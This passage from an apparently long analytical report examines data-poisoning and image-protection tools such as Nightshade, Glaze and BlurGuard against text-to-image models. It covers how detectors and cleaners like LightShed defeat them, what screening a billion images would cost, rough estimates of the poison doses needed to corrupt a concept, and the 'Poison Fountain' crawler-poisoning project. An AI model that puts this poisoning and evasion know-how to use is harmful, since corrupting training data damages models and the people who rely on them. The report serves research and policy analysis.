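BlurGuard keeps 93% of its effect after cleaning, largely because its effect is much smaller to begin with. After cleaning, it is only about 10% stronger than AdvDM, the next best. Combining BlurGuard's blurring with Mist's method works better, raising the score after cleaning from 91 to 138. The BlurGuard paper also reports a clear lead in tests where the editor replaced only part of a picture.

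Nobody has shown that BlurGuard's approach would work for Nightshade. BlurGuard only has to spoil an edit, but a Nightshade image has to carry the features of a particular concept, which might be harder with a restricted perturbation. The seven cleaning methods didn't include LightShed. BlurGuard's code is public, so a defender could generate examples and train a detector on them, even if the perturbation's mix of coarse and fine patterns looks natural.

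### Leaving an image out or cleaning it

Shan told Keegan that artists also win in a sense if a developer detects their altered images and drops them. Nightshade would then act as a "do-not-train" filter, as Shan and colleagues put it in their paper. Artists can't reliably check whether a company respects an opt-out list or a robots.txt file, but a developer that fears poison has its own reason to leave the images out.

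This argument works for artists who mainly want their own work excluded. It is less convincing as a defence of Nightshade's larger aim, which is to push companies to pay for licences. If a company can detect altered pictures cheaply, it can drop them and keep scraping everyone else's. Nightshade would then protect the pictures its users alter but put little pressure on the company to pay.

Cleaning a poisoned image defeats both aims of the poison, because the picture can then be used for training without corrupting the model. LightShed flags poisoned images and produces cleaned copies, so a trainer can either discard an image or use the cleaned version.

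A developer with a large dataset often has little reason to clean altered images instead of dropping them. If a million of its billion pictures were altered, dropping them would remove only 0.1% of the data. Dropping is also safer, because cleaning can leave some perturbations in place. A mimic who wants the style of one artist can't replace that artist's 20 pictures, so they have much more to gain from cleaning them. The same could be true of a developer who specifically wants recent professional art, if the artists who make it are the ones using these tools.

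### Scanning a billion images

Processing a billion images at one second each takes about 278,000 GPU hours. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took a little over 150,000, so any method slower than about half a second per image would use more computing time than training that model did. At the 45 seconds per image measured on an older card, DiffPure would need 12.5 million hours. In some tests, Pleimling and colleagues used GPT-4o on only a selection of images because of its price. Even at a hypothetical one cent per image, processing a billion images would cost $10 million.

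Detection should take much less compute than cleaning, because an autoencoder processes each image in one pass while a diffusion model usually takes many steps. A detector that handled 50 images per second would finish a billion in about 5,600 GPU hours. The developer could then clean only the flagged images. If one image in a thousand were flagged, even DiffPure would take 12,500 hours to clean them.

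The number of false alarms is harder to estimate. If a detector flags none of $n$ clean images, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. If LightShed flagged none of 4,000 clean images, the rate could be up to 0.075%, or 750,000 false alarms in a billion. To show that there would be fewer than 1,000, it would have to process about 3 million clean images without flagging any. Those images would also have to resemble a web crawl, including grainy photographs.

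If a developer only drops flagged images, losing 750,000 good ones hardly matters, because similarity filters already discard far more. The wrongly flagged images would matter if most of them were of one kind, such as old film photographs, or if the developer used the flags to block the people who posted them. Cleaning every image, by contrast, alters all the harmless ones too.

### New versions and unreleased tools

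Developers can update a protection tool in response to a cleaning method. Hönig and colleagues told the affected teams about their results before publishing, and Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to resist the methods in the study. *GLEAN* (2024) then described a cleaner trained on Glaze 2.1 and called its results promising.

The person training the model usually has the advantage of acting last. An artist has to choose a protection before posting a picture, and as Hönig and colleagues point out, updating the protection later doesn't protect copies that have already been downloaded. A developer can store a picture today and clean it with a method developed two years later.

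Each public release also gives defenders material to build a new detector. LightShed's developers share their code only on request and for research, according to the project page, which quotes one of them, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, as hoping to "co-evolve defenses" with artists. Restricting the code slows casual misuse, but a company with the published paper and a copy of Nightshade could build its own version.

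An attacker could use the published Nightshade method to write a private tool, and defenders wouldn't have its output to train a detector on. LightShed might still recognise the altered images if their perturbations resemble Nightshade's, but its 99.98% detection rate is for images from the public tool. Developers who worry more about poisoning by a carmaker or a hostile government than by artists can't assume that the attacker used the public tool.

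## Have these tools damaged any model in use?

There is no public evidence that these tools have damaged a model in use. A search of research papers, developers' reports and news coverage up to December 2026 found no publicly used text-to-image model damaged by Nightshade and no developer reporting such damage. In the experiments that did corrupt a model, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, which artists can't do.

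### What the download figures count

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024, Zhao told VentureBeat. By March 2025 it had over 2 million downloads, according to Engelbrecht. Glaze had passed 5 million by then. The latest published figure seems to be from June 2025, when the University of Cambridge put the two tools' combined downloads at almost nine million. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* puts that total at more than 8.8 million.

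These figures are counts of downloads, not of people or pictures. An artist may download the program again for a new computer, or try it once and dislike how the picture looks. Researchers who build detectors also download it.

Surveys give more information about actual use. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 artists, of whom 169 had taken steps to protect themselves from AI. Of those 169, 71% use Glaze, which is about 120 people, or 59% of the whole sample. Some artists also mentioned Nightshade, but the study gives no number for it. The researchers recruited through artists' professional networks, and Shan and Zhao were on the team, so Glaze use is probably higher in this sample than among artists in general.

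Zhao told VentureBeat that the team had advised early users to wait before posting images treated only with Nightshade, because it had not fully tested how the tool works with Glaze. Many artists responded by running both programs, one after the other.

### From a download to a poisoned training set

A downloaded tool can harm a model only if an artist posts a picture altered with it and a crawler collects that picture. The perturbation has to survive any resizing and compression by the website and the trainer. The picture also has to pass the trainer's filters, with a caption that names the target concept. Even then, it has little effect unless enough other poisoned pictures target the same concept, preferably with the same destination concept.

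Some of the artists' other defences can keep poisoned images out of training data. Liu and colleagues found that artists commonly post less work, post it at lower resolution, or move to platforms that better protect them from AI crawlers. A poisoned image can't affect a model if crawlers can't reach it, and a minimum-size filter may remove a low-resolution copy.

Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 personal websites of members of two American artists' associations. About a fifth were on ArtStation, which presents automated visitors with a CAPTCHA-like challenge. Another fifth were on Squarespace, where 17% of the artists had asked AI crawlers not to visit. Including sites on Carbonmade, a smaller host, artists or their hosts discourage the crawlers that would have to collect the poisoned images on roughly a quarter of all the sites.

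Captions are another weak point, because artists don't usually title their pictures with training sets in mind. *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, the Glaze Project's home page, displays five artworks called *No Worries If Not*, *Untitled*, *Musa Victoriosa*, *Mystic* and *Mermaid*. If the web caption were just the title, perhaps only *Mermaid* would plainly name something that people ask a model to draw. Recaptioning would help the poison here, since a VLM can write "a mermaid" whatever the title is.

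Suppose one in ten of the 2 million downloads leads to someone posting five altered pictures online. That would make a million pictures, half the number of downloads. The download count is real, but the other figures are invented.

| Step | Share assumed to pass | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Artists post altered pictures | – | 1,000,000 |
| A crawler collects the picture for training | 10% | 100,000 |
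| The perturbation survives resizing and compression | 50% | 50,000 |
| The picture passes the similarity filter and other filters | 40% | 20,000 |
| The training caption names the target concept | 50% | 10,000 |

Ten thousand poisons may be too few to corrupt a concept, because artists who don't coordinate draw different things. Spread evenly over 1,000 subjects, the 10,000 pictures come to 10 each, while it took about 100 to corrupt a concept in the laboratory.

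Some subjects are more popular, so suppose that 5% of the pictures, or 500, show dragons. The rough 2% rule for training from scratch would require about 12,500 dragon pictures in a collection the size of LAION-Aesthetic, or 25 times as many. If the 500 were split evenly among five destination concepts, only 100 would train the model toward each one.

The attack would still fail if a developer continued training an existing model on a small update, although the laboratory results suggest otherwise. An update of 100,000 pairs drawn at random from that collection would contain, on average, fewer than 0.1 poisoned dragon images, whereas in the experiments all of the poison was in the update. Poison could be similarly concentrated outside the laboratory if a developer built an update mostly from recent work on a few art sites where Nightshade was popular.

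The result also depends heavily on the assumed rates. Doubling all four gives 8,000 dragons, and halving them gives about 31. Nobody has published measurements of these rates for Nightshade, so even with an exact download count, we would know very little about how much poison is in a training set.

Copyright owners would have better odds if they coordinated, and Shan and colleagues suggest they could agree on which concepts to attack. At the example's 1% survival rate, getting 12,500 dragons into the collection would still take 1.25 million posts, all aimed the same way. A loose group of illustrators would probably struggle to make that many, but a company that can generate and post pictures automatically might manage it.

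Wrecking a whole model would take far more poison. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* describes a lecture in which Zhao said that a model with 500 poisoned prompts is useless for anything but random pixels. His team saw this in SDXL, but a third of the training data was poison. Even a 5% share of poison, which badly damaged LD-CC, would mean roughly 30 million poisoned samples in a collection of 600 million pairs. Zhao was more cautious when the Nightshade paper first appeared. AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* reports him saying that real damage to larger, more powerful models would take thousands of poisoned samples.

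### Looking for a harmed model

The same article quotes Vitaly Shmatikov, a Cornell security researcher who was not involved in the work, as saying that nobody had yet seen poisoning attacks on modern models "in the wild". That still seems to be true of Nightshade. Its developers would have good reason to publicise a success, but in November 2026 the news on the Glaze Project home page mentioned no damaged model, only software updates and an award for Shan.

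This silence is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. A company that found its model drawing cats for "dog" could revert to an earlier version before release and tell nobody. Zhao said in January 2024 that his team had not heard from OpenAI, Midjourney or Stability AI and did not expect to. A single corrupted word might also go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the model already drew that subject badly.

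Some models have had little chance to be poisoned. MOSS-Image, for example, trains partly on Re-LAION and DataComp, whose links come from crawls that predate Nightshade. An altered picture could enter those collections if an artist replaced the file at an old link and the trainer downloaded it afterwards, but probably few artists have done that. If a model trained on such old links works well, that is almost no evidence about whether Nightshade is effective.

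Independent replication could show whether the published doses are right, even if no company discloses damage. Another team would have to make the poisons, mix them with at least 100,000 clean pairs, train a model and count the failures. The search found no such study. The closest is *Awakening the Hydra*, in which a separate team's tests support the basic claim that Nightshade's images can corrupt a model but don't show how many poisons would be enough in a web crawl.

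Other papers repeat the claim without testing it, so they do not independently confirm it. Martin and colleagues, for example, write that even tens of poisoned samples can significantly bias a concept, but they cite the Nightshade paper for this, and their own experiments examine the perturbations.

### Why most hobby tests don't settle it

People have also posted home experiments in which Nightshade or Glaze appears to do nothing. On Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that a user's screenshots showed "inference, not training". Inference means running a finished model, whereas Nightshade is supposed to act during training.

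A more serious home test is to fine-tune a model on a small folder of altered pictures, which is closer to the situation Glaze was built for. If the folder holds 20 pictures by one artist, they may show 20 different subjects. That leaves one poison per concept, and the Nightshade paper never claimed that one would be enough.

A test with 20 altered dog pictures and no clean ones would be more interesting. If the model learned to draw dogs correctly from them, that would suggest the perturbation has little effect on that model's encoder. Successful poisoning would prove less, because there would be no clean pictures to counteract it.

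### Does the threat change what companies do?

Nightshade's stated aim is to raise the cost of unlicensed training data. It can do this without ruining a model if companies worry enough about poison to spend money on avoiding it.

Critics say artists may feel safer than they are. LightShed's developers write in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection". Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without consent. Updates don't necessarily help. When Hönig and colleagues tried Glaze 2.0 at its highest setting on one cartoonist's work, the changes were more visible than before, but the protection held up no better against noisy upscaling.

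The harm would come from artists posting work they would otherwise have kept offline. This is plausible, but the search found no study that measures it. The survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that many artists are not so trusting. Most of those who had just learned about robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it, yet 47% of all the artists surveyed already used it or were interested in doing so. Artists may well use Nightshade despite similar doubts.

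Critics and makers disagree partly about what the tool is for. The critics mostly ask whether an artist can keep a picture out of a model, and on that question the evidence favours them. The makers ask whether the tool makes scraping more expensive. It does, but for the public version of Nightshade the increase looks small. If a detector like LightShed could scan a billion images in about 5,600 GPU hours, the bill at $2 an hour would be around $11,000. Licensing the same images at one cent each would cost $10 million. New or private versions of the tool would cost companies more.

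Other kinds of poison could add to that cost. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of faulty code. Its organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", so a licence fee would not satisfy them. Landymore says nobody yet knows how many sites will join in or whether companies can easily filter out the code. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing data poisoning as a growing online movement with a large risk of collateral damage. Neither article documents a model that the movement has harmed.

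A rise in licensing would not be enough to show that Nightshade deters anyone, because it could have other causes. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular websites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belong to publishers that had signed deals with OpenAI. These are largely news, magazine and question-and-answer sites, so poisoned pictures are unlikely to explain the deals. AI companies also face more than thirty copyright lawsuits, and European rules are pushing them to respect robots.txt. OpenAI restricted imitations of living artists in 2025 after a public argument about pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company.

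Internal records would be much better evidence. They might show that a company dropped a source, bought a licence or paid for screening because its staff were worried about altered images, and the copyright lawsuits could make such records public. Outsiders could look for a smaller effect in public datasets by checking whether new collections leave out Nightshade images more often than similar unaltered pictures from the same sites. They would have to allow for the poisoned images that an ordinary similarity filter removes anyway.
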